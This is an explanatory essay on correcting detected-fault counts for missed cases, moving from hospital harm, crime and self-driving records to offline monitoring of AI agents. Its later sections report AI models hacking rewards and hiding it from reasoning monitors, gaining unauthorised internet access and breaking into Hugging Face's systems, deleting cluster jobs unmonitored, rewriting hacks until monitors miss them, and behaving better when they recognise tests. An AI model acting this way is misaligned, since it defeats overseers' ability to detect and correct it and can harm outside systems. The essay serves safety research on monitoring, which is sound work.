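### Reading the two numbers together

Suppose a checker finds 120 of 200 faults, customers complain about half of the faults that reach them, and a survey estimates the true count correctly. The table shows how the figures might look a year later:

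| Pattern | Sensitivity | Detected count | Complaints | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.6 | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| Both the count and the outside measures fall | 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Only the count falls | 0.3 | 60 | 70 | 200 |
| Only the outside measures fall | 0.8 | 120 | 15 | 150 |
| Neither falls | 0.6 | 150 | 50 | 250 |

If customers complain about a share *h* of the faults that reach them, then

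true count = detected count + complaints / h

If detected faults and complaints both fall while *h* stays the same, the true number of faults must have fallen too. This holds for any value of *h*, so there is no need to estimate it.

If the count of detected faults falls but the outcome measure does not, detection has probably weakened, though there may also be some real improvement. Suppose detected faults drop from 120 to 60 while complaints rise from 40 to 50. If customers complain about half the faults they receive, the total number of faults has fallen from 200 to 160. If they complain about only a tenth, the total has risen from 520 to 560. A survey that covers all faults would show whether the total fell, without an estimate of *h*.

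If the count of detected faults stays level while complaints fall, it means that faults have become rarer and the checker is finding a larger share of them. If the count rises while complaints fall, better detection alone may explain both changes. If neither falls, there is no sign of improvement, and if both rise, the true number of faults has risen.

These readings assume that exposure and *h* stay the same, but a change in *h* can be hard to spot. If the checker's sensitivity drops to 0.3 and the company also makes complaining so tedious that only a tenth of affected customers complain, the detected count falls and complaints fall from 40 to 14, even though there are still 200 faults.

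### Harm in hospitals

Hospitals have several ways to count *adverse events*, the injuries that medical care causes or contributes to. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three of them on the same 795 admissions to three large US hospitals, including voluntary reporting by staff and automated indicators that search the codes hospitals assign when a patient leaves.

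The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured review of patients' charts. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they check whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor confirms the result.

At one hospital, a separate team also read everything available about each patient, which allowed the researchers to estimate each method's sensitivity:

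| Method | Adverse events found at the three hospitals | Share of all events found | Share of harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% | 0% |

The three totals add up to 393, the number of events found in all. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. In the second case, the two weaker methods may have found more events than the table shows. But the full review at one hospital supports the main result, since voluntary reports there identified none of the harmed patients.

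More severe events were not much more likely to be reported, and voluntary reports included none of the eight events in the most serious category, death. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect is not an obvious explanation for the missing reports. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the Global Trigger Tool, partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that a chart shows only the harm that somebody wrote down, so the true number of events was probably higher.

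### Why more reports can be good news

When staff report only 1% of adverse events, the number of reports depends mostly on their willingness to report. If staff at these hospitals had reported 5% instead, and adverse events had fallen by a quarter, reports would still have risen from 4 to about 15. Many safety bodies therefore treat more reports as a good sign. A hospital with very few reports is more likely to be underreporting events than to be safe, and it has less to learn from.

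More reports of harm can mean better reporting or more harm, and telling which requires a measure that doesn't depend on reports. The inspector general of the US health department has provided one by having reviewers examine the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The 2018 sample of 770 patients alone has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so these figures are not good evidence of a change.

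Hospitals' own records changed much more. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* reports that hospitals' incident reports included 14% of the harm that reviewers found in the first study. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that in the second study, hospitals had not captured 49% of the events and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, so they had captured between 35% and 51%. If harmed patients suffered the same number of events on average in both years, recorded harm per patient rose between 2.3-fold and 3.4-fold. Anyone who relied on hospitals' records would have thought that care had become far more dangerous.

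TechTarget takes these figures to mean that hospitals have become better at capturing harm, but HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* says only that they may have. The caution is sensible because the first study looked at incident reports, while the second counted an event as captured if any of the hospital's surveillance systems included it. Some of the increase may therefore come from the wider definition. The inspector general could find out how much by recalculating the later figure using incident reports alone.

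Definitions also affect how much harm hospitals record. In the first study, staff had not considered 61% of the harm reportable. The second, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly.

The US government publishes each nursing home's rate of serious falls on its Care Compare website, where the public can compare homes, but the rates come from assessments that the homes fill in themselves. The inspector general checked these assessments against falls that had put a resident in hospital. Homes had failed to report 43% of the 42,236 falls, according to HHS OIG (2026), and the unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. If residents fell equally often in both places, South Dakota's published rate would be 2.2 times Washington's.

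HHS OIG's *Nursing homes failed to report 43 percent of falls with major injury* found that the homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to report these falls. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found the same pattern among home health agencies. A family that chose the nursing home with the fewest recorded falls could easily have chosen one that recorded falls poorly.

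### Recorded crime and the victim survey

The best-known independent check on a count of detected cases is the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1981 and includes crimes that victims never reported to the police.

*Crime Recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate HMIC (now HMICFRS), showed why such a check is necessary. Inspectors examined more than 8,000 reports of crime and found that police had failed to record 19% of them. Applied nationally, that rate meant more than 800,000 unrecorded crimes a year. The share was higher for sexual offences, at 26%, and highest for violence. The inspectors looked mainly where they expected to find crimes, so they may have missed others that the police had filed as anti-social behaviour.

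Police could also cancel a recorded crime if they found evidence that no crime had taken place. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and judged 664 (20%) to be wrong. But forces cancelled only about 3% of recorded crimes, so wrong cancellations affected the total much less than the failure to record crimes.

The inspectors found little hard evidence of dishonest manipulation. They mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, although several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew accreditation from the police-recorded crime figures, and ONS now describes them as a better guide to police activity than to crime trends.

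A downward trend can be real despite a large undercount. The survey's estimate of violent incidents fell 79%, from 4.5 million in 1995 to 939,000 in the year to June 2026. No change in police recording could have produced that fall. The estimate kept falling after 2014, even as better recording pushed up the police figures.

For some crimes, ONS prefers the police figures. The survey estimated 54,000 robberies in the latest year, but this estimate varies widely from year to year because so few of the people interviewed had been robbed. Police figures are also better for homicide, partly because the victims can't be interviewed.

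Hospital admissions provide an outside check on police figures for knife crime. Police recorded 6% fewer offences involving knives or other sharp instruments in the year to June 2026. Over the same period, hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object fell by 8%, from 3,509 to 3,218, a drop of about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. Doctors admit patients whether or not the police record a crime, so weaker recording could not explain both falls. However, admissions cover only the more serious injuries and provide little information about the many offences in which someone uses a knife as a threat.

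### Public records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on media reports, is one possible outside check on what AI companies say about their own systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tested how closely the database follows a more complete record by comparing its self-driving incidents with California's collision reports. California requires companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles driven each year.

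The database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong.) Some matches would occur by chance. If each series kept its own mix of phases but the months were in random order, the expected agreement would be 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two series achieved:

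kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so 0.062 is close to none.

Part of this result was unavoidable because the database contained no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California had collisions throughout and never entered that phase. Even if the two series had matched in all the other 39 months, kappa would have been only about 0.40. They matched in only a third of those 39 months, and chance alone would have produced about eight matches, so the agreement was still poor. The database also favours dramatic events, while the state's record includes minor collisions, so the two could follow different trends without either being wrong.

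An automatic search for sudden changes in level found three in the database and five in California's record, but only two coincided. The database showed no trace of California's other three shifts. The researchers think these reflect disruption to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations by Cruise, a self-driving company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues that experts can recover important shifts by reading the individual reports. However, the researchers read the reports themselves and also analysed California's data, so a stronger test would use experts who had never seen that data.

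The mileage data made it possible to adjust for the amount of driving. The number of incidents in the database hardly changed between December 2020 and November 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The researchers therefore attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than growing risk. But a fall of that size would not be unusual if the rate had stayed the same (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change.

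There is no mandatory record of deepfakes to compare with the database. The researchers found a lasting increase in deepfake incidents from March 2022, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools. The increase remained when they varied the settings of their model, but this doesn't show that the result is correct, because every version used the same media reports.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the database to ask who discovers AI incidents. Of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, organisations' own monitoring found 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the other 456.

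Internal monitoring may catch more than 5% of incidents, because Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the database probably leaves out many that organisations find and fix privately. Suppose monitoring finds 800 of 1,000 incidents, or 80%. If 1% of those 800 become public, along with three-quarters of the 200 that monitoring missed, the database will contain 8 incidents found internally and 150 found by outsiders, so the internal share will still be about 5%. The share could also change from year to year because companies become more or less willing to disclose what they find. Requiring companies to disclose every serious incident, however they found it, would make the comparison much more informative.

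### Delays, small numbers and unnoticed harm

Outside measures often arrive late. The crime survey published in October 2026 covers some crimes from as early as July 2024. Reports about self-driving vehicles reached the AI Incident Database an average of 170 days after the incident. Recent periods therefore tend to look better than they were. An analyst can avoid this by allowing each period the same amount of time for reports to arrive, for example by comparing products sold in January and July on the complaints customers made within six months of purchase.

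Serious harm may also be too rare to show a trend. If harms follow a Poisson distribution and exposure is constant, an organisation needs about 50 harms in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. It needs about 350 to detect a fall of a fifth and about 1,500 to detect a fall of a tenth. Police in England and Wales recorded 512 homicides in the year to June 2026, so a 10% fall from one year to the next could easily go undetected even in national figures. Less serious harms are more common, but people are less likely to report them.

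The way the outside measure is collected can change as well. The crime survey's estimate of the share of people who had experienced domestic abuse rose from 7.8% in the year to March 2025 to 9.6% a year later, just after changes to the questionnaire. ONS believes some of the increase is real but that the new questions probably affected its size. The pandemic also stopped face-to-face interviews, leaving two years without estimates. Asking a random half of the sample the old questions for a year would show how much difference the new ones make.

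Finally, some faults harm people who never find out. If billing software overcharges customers by a penny, few will notice or complain. Complaints would stay near zero whether the fault became more or less common. The company would have to re-inspect a sample of bills or plant some wrong ones to learn whether its checks still worked.

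## Measuring what monitors of deployed AI systems miss

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running programs, editing files and using websites. It can do harm that nobody notices, such as deleting a backup midway through a long job when the user looks only at the final result. Large developers run too many agents for people to read everything the agents do, so they use a *monitor*, usually another AI model, to read the records and flag suspicious behaviour. Most monitoring is *offline*, meaning the monitor reads the record after the agent has acted.

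### Four stages between an action and a count

Software first picks a sample of the records. The monitor flags some of the sample, a filter discards the flags that look like false alarms, and people read the rest. If a dashboard shows only the incidents that these people confirm, then on average

confirmed incidents = true count × share sampled × share flagged × share kept × share confirmed

Each share is a percentage of the harmful records that reach that stage. The shares are 50%, 90%, 50% and 80% in the table's first column, and have fallen to 40%, 80%, 40% and 70% in the second.

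| | First month | Every stage slips | Use doubles | Use doubles, but reviewers' time does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Harmful records | 400 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Sampled | 200 | 160 | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 180 | 128 | 360 | 360 |
| Kept by the filter | 90 | 51 | 180 | 180 |
| Confirmed by people | 72 | 36 | 144 | 72 |
| Confirmed per million records | 72 | 36 | 72 | 36 |

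In the second column, no stage's share fell by more than a fifth, but the confirmed count halved.

When use doubles and nothing else changes, the count doubles too, but the rate per million records stays the same because the agents behave as before. In the last column, however, reviewers have time to read only as many records as in the first month, so half of the records the filter kept go unread. The count stays at 72 and the rate per million records halves, although harmful behaviour is just as common. Reviewers would miss less of it if they started with the most suspicious records and the ranking was good.

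Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run into a similar limit. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, faster than it could vet them. People had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, but they couldn't keep up with the problems and dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. A developer that publishes a falling incident rate should therefore also publish how many flags nobody read.

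### How much the monitors read

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, gives unusually detailed figures for the monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily in its own work and released to a few customers. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its *reasoning text*, the notes that a model writes to itself as it works. Another also reads the context, which includes the agent's instructions and earlier steps. Both cover most internal users, at these rates:

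| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output from the most common agent software | Agent's text | 100% |
| Other reasoning and output with signs of tool use | Agent's text | 5% |
| Records with consequential actions, from the most common agent software | Text and context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Text and context | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Text and context | 0.02% |

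The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the same rates four months later, with a newer Claude model as the second monitor. People read about 50 records a week in both April and August, so if agents did more work in August, people read a smaller share of it.

The second monitor can see earlier steps, so sampling a quarter of the actions covers more than a quarter of the sessions. If the software samples each step independently, the chance that it picks at least one of *n* steps is

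1 − (1 − sampling rate)ⁿ

If a monitor samples 25% of consequential actions, a session with ten of them has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of being sampled at least once. For a session with 100 steps, the chance is 18% if 0.2% of steps are sampled, and 2% if 0.02% are. These figures slightly overstate the chance of catching harm, because a sample from early in a session can't reveal harm that comes later. Coverage also depends on how people use agents. If the typical session shrank from ten consequential actions to two, the 94% would drop to 44% even if the sampling rate stayed the same.

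### Testing the monitors with planted records

Anthropic measured the monitors' sensitivity mainly with planted records of harmful behaviour. The monitor that reads only the agent's text flagged 96% to 97% of the reasoning from tests in which a model pursued a hidden side task. It flagged 72% of single reasoning texts that a model had written while playing a misaligned character. In some of the texts it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. An organisation that counts only completed actions as faults might exclude these texts, so for its purposes the monitor's sensitivity may be higher than 72%.

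Anthropic also changed the second monitor, from a version that gave its verdict immediately to one that reasons first. The results for the two versions were:

| Records | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks, agent without reasoning text | 89% | 94% |
| Hidden side tasks, agent with reasoning text | 94% | 97% |
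| Successful hidden side tasks in a test closer to internal work (69 records) | 70% | 93% |
| A hard benchmark (20 records, three runs each) | 90% | 87% |
| Real internal records of reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Most of the figures improved. The seven real records are probably the best guide to everyday faults, but seven is too few to tell whether the new version catches those faults better or worse.

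The last row shows why a change in the number of flags is not reliable evidence of a change in behaviour. Flags on ordinary traffic more than tripled, while sensitivity to the synthetic records in the first row rose by only a tenth. Most of the extra flags were therefore probably false alarms, unless the new monitor detects subtle problems that the synthetic records don't include or the traffic had changed. Switching from the new monitor to the old one would have cut the number of flags by 70%, which a manager might have mistaken for better behaviour. Running both versions on the same stored traffic would show how much of the change came from the monitor.

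A monitor with high average recall can still have a serious weakness. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get harmful records past the second monitor. The new version withstood about three-quarters of the tester's ordinary strategies, up from half, but flagged almost none of the records made with the best strategy. Recall was also lower for very long records, so longer jobs could weaken detection even if the monitor stayed the same.

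During training, Anthropic uses separate monitors to look for *reward hacks*, in which a model games the score instead of doing the task. In a test on a set of realistic hacks, one key component of this system caught about 90% of them. A hack counted as caught if the component flagged it often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe problem. The 90% is therefore the share of different hacks that would have come to staff's attention. An analyst cannot use it to correct a count of occurrences, because it does not measure the share of occurrences flagged. Detection also held up better against a single attempt to disguise a hack than against repeated attempts.

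### What four out of five proves

The filter after the second monitor discards 95% of the flags. At a flag rate of 1%, a million ordinary records would produce 10,000 flags, and the filter would keep 500. To check whether it also discarded harmful records, Anthropic added five planted records from an internal exercise to one day's traffic, and the filter surfaced four.

That is a pass rate of 80%, but five records give a very imprecise estimate. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the pass rate *p* at which four or five successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

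5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.28

At the upper end, four or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.99

The filter may therefore pass on nearly every harmful record or lose more than two-thirds of them. Even a filter that lost half would pass on at least four out of five in 19% of such tests. If people confirmed 20 incidents and every other stage were perfect, the true count could be anywhere from 20 to 71. If the filter passed on 48 of 60 harmful test records, the pass rate would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 68% to 89%.

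Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter that follows the first monitor. It also regularly updated the filters without measuring the effect on recall, so the result for the second filter may not apply to later versions. The company could test every new version on a set of planted records before adopting it.

The filter can drop real faults. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the reviewers. Anthropic thinks this was because the filter prioritises more dangerous kinds of behaviour. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it leaves many accidents out of the confirmed count. The pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions that the company knew about, and some dishonesty that nobody had found by other means.

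Rates from such a pipeline need correcting for missed cases, like any other detected count. Anthropic reports that its automated pipeline found Mythos Preview being dishonest about misbehaviour, or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or two per million. If the pipeline caught only a quarter of such cases, the true rate could be as high as eight per million.

Anthropic argues that imperfect monitoring would still probably reveal a dangerous model, because a model that attacked once would probably attack again. If the pipeline catches each attack with probability 0.2, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. If that probability drops to 0.1, the chance is still 65%. This is a reasonable argument that monitoring would reveal a problem, but it doesn't help to measure a trend, because the drop would halve the expected count of detected attacks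 even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The argument also assumes that every attack has some chance of detection, and attacks in traffic that no monitor reads have none.

### Eleven months without classifiers

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to recognise and block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's August risk report, reports that about 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

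The gap opened when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so the total number of flags across all traffic would have been too low from the start, and a chart would not have shown a sudden fall. A separate count for contractors would have shown zero flags every month, which is implausible for a working classifier. When Claude Sonnet 5 later re-scanned what the contractors had written, it flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about 109 a month. If the original classifiers had flagged even a tenth as many, and the flags were independent, the chance of a month with none would have been about one in 50,000. An automatic alert for any type of traffic with no flags could have exposed the gap within weeks.

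Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

How reassuring this is depends on the re-scan's sensitivity. If the re-scan flags half of all harmful transcripts, finding none rules out five or more with 95% confidence, but if it flags only a tenth, finding none rules out only 29 or more. The red-teaming transcripts add further uncertainty, because 30 clean ones are compatible with as many as about 34 harmful ones among the 378. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026, so these transcripts deserve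 as much attention as the other 62.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist. It raised its February assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because that assessment had not considered the contractor platforms.

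Sometimes a fault is discovered only through the damage it causes. ai.rud.is describes another case from the August report. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

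### Tests that reached the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company discovered only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

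*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent incidents of this kind to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment. The delay at OpenAI may have occurred because no monitor was reading the records of these tests, which would be a failure of coverage, or because a monitor read them but nobody acted in time, which would be a failure of sensitivity or of the response to flags. Running the company's usual monitors on the stored records would help to distinguish these explanations. If those monitors flagged the attack, the main problem was that they had not been running or that nobody had acted on their flags.

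OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. The review began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter of 2 September from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly.

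The first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of runs that also turned out to have internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports finding a fourth incident, from January, in that group. At the end of June, the company had recorded no such incidents for 2026, although at least two of the four had already happened.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents are a small test of recall, so the exact 95% interval for recall is wide, from 40% to 100%. The test was also easy, because staff already knew what these incidents looked like when they designed the search.

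The main cause was a lack of coverage. The April document had already noted that offline monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, or most evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its most advanced models. Its count of incidents may now rise for that reason alone. An analyst judging the trend should compare only the types of traffic monitored in both periods.

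More coverage would not have been enough in every case. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the known incidents, the monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. The new offline monitors caught all but the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the tests, so the results may overstate how well the monitors would do on unfamiliar ones.

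The episode weakens Anthropic's argument in its risk reports that monitoring would probably have revealed any serious misbehaviour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company did not notice its models' unintended internet access until events at OpenAI led it to look back.

### What outsiders need to know

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders can't assess offline monitoring systems from what developers publish. It knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about offline monitoring.

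It criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to human reviewers. Anthropic's test with five records partly addresses this, but it covered one filter and did not include sampling or human review.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 obvious incidents and 100 subtle ones, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. If employees notice 20 incidents, all of them obvious, the monitor will have flagged all 20, although its sensitivity is only 50%. Capture-recapture has the same problem, because two detectors that miss the same kinds of faults make the total look too small.

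GovAI makes five recommendations, each of which would supply part of the correction:

| Recommendation | Why it matters for the count |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Gives coverage |
| Report the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers | Gives the combined sensitivity of monitor and filter |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Gives the reviewers' sensitivity |
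| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Shows how incomplete recent counts are |
| Make planted attacks similar to the attacks a real model might attempt | Determines whether the measured shares apply to real attacks |

Suppose a developer monitors half of its traffic, 80% of planted attacks in that traffic reach reviewers, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. The pipeline then catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of attacks, so 18 confirmed attacks imply about 50 in total. This estimate assumes that attacks are equally common in the monitored and unmonitored halves, which is why GovAI wants separate figures for each type of deployment. If reviewers escalated only 45% the next year, a fall to nine confirmed attacks would reflect weaker review, because the estimated total would still be about 50.

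The five recommendations alone would not be enough to follow a trend. The developer would also have to repeat the tests in each period with equally difficult attacks, and publish how much work its agents did. It should give the dates of changes to monitors, filters and sampling rates, so that readers can check whether a fall in the number of detected faults coincides with one of these changes.

### Independent evaluators inside the company

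Even a developer that followed all five recommendations could choose easy tests or overlook a whole type of traffic, as Anthropic did with its contractors. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators, usually working at the developer's offices, get access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. So far, most outside evaluators have tested models before release through an external connection. This access lets them learn what a model does in a test, but not whether the developer's monitors are running or what happens to the flags. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspection.

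METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 were the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. None was as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents because there were so many records, so they may have missed things too.

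The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic has also given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened, so it can look for incidents that Anthropic missed as well as explain the known ones.

Developers may hesitate to work with evaluators because evaluators may see trade secrets, their findings could cause legal trouble or damage a company's reputation, and helping them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, and agreeing in advance on how to publish findings and remove sensitive details. They also want evaluators to keep editorial control and to state whether any omissions affect their conclusions. Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic, for example, withholds descriptions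 of its monitors' weaknesses partly so that future models won't learn about them from their training data. But a developer could publish coverage and recall figures without explaining how to get past a monitor.

They also recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A single visit would be of limited use for tracking a trend because developers change their filters and monitors so often. A permanent evaluator could plant records without the monitoring team's knowledge and follow each one until a person reads it or a filter discards it. The evaluator could also compare the monitors' coverage with a full list of where the company's models run, which might have exposed the contractor gap long before April 2026.

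## When training or testing changes what an AI system shows

Developers often use what a monitor finds to train the next version of a model. If training penalises flagged outputs, the model changes in whatever way reduces the flags. It may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving without the signs the monitor detects. People and firms under inspection adapt too, but they have to work out what the inspector looks for, whereas training adjusts the model automatically.

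The number of flagged faults can fall because the model has improved or because detection has weakened. A check that played no part in the training, such as running the model's programs on hidden tests, could show which happened.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. More levels with the coin in the same place would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, a monitor that was used in training may be unable to distinguish a model that has learned not to cheat from one that has learned not to mention cheating.

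### Training against a monitor

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its reasoning text. The monitor then flagged less hacking, but the model kept hacking without writing about it.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, give figures for a similar case. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to solve short programming problems. It could see some of the tests that its programs had to pass, and the training encouraged it to pass them while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The researchers used other, hidden tests to identify programs that passed only by cheating. They then chose a version of the model that often cheated and concealed it, and tried two ways of making its reasoning more informative:

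| Model | Answers that cheat | Cheating answers flagged | Other answers flagged | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| After the full repair | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| After a repair without limits on answers | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 23.8% |

The last column follows from the others by the apparent-rate formula. At first, the monitor flagged only 1.6% of answers, although 86% involved cheating. The full repair cut cheating by more than two-thirds, but flags rose eightfold. Anyone who looked only at the flags would have thought the repair had made the model worse. This case is extreme because the researchers selected a model that concealed its cheating, so it shows how large the error can be but not how often it happens.

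The repair rewards reasoning that helps to predict the answer. For each problem, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and answer. The researchers compare the probability of each answer after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the reasoning texts sampled for that problem:

reward = [ln(probability after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability)] / length of answer

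If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the part in brackets is ln 4, or 1.39. If the reasoning gives no more information about the answer than the other texts do, the reward is zero. The reward does not depend on the monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The full repair also limits how much training can change the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

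Such training can make misbehaviour more visible without reducing it, which raises the number of flags, or it can replace misbehaviour with better behaviour, which lowers the number. The hidden tests show that better behaviour replaced at least some of the cheating here.

In a related test without further training, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite records of reward hacks that Anthropic's training monitors reliably caught. After one rewrite, all the hacks still triggered enough flags for Anthropic to treat them as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this setup unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against these monitors, but the result shows why it avoids doing so.

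### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real work and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, although the model still misbehaves in 10% of real work.

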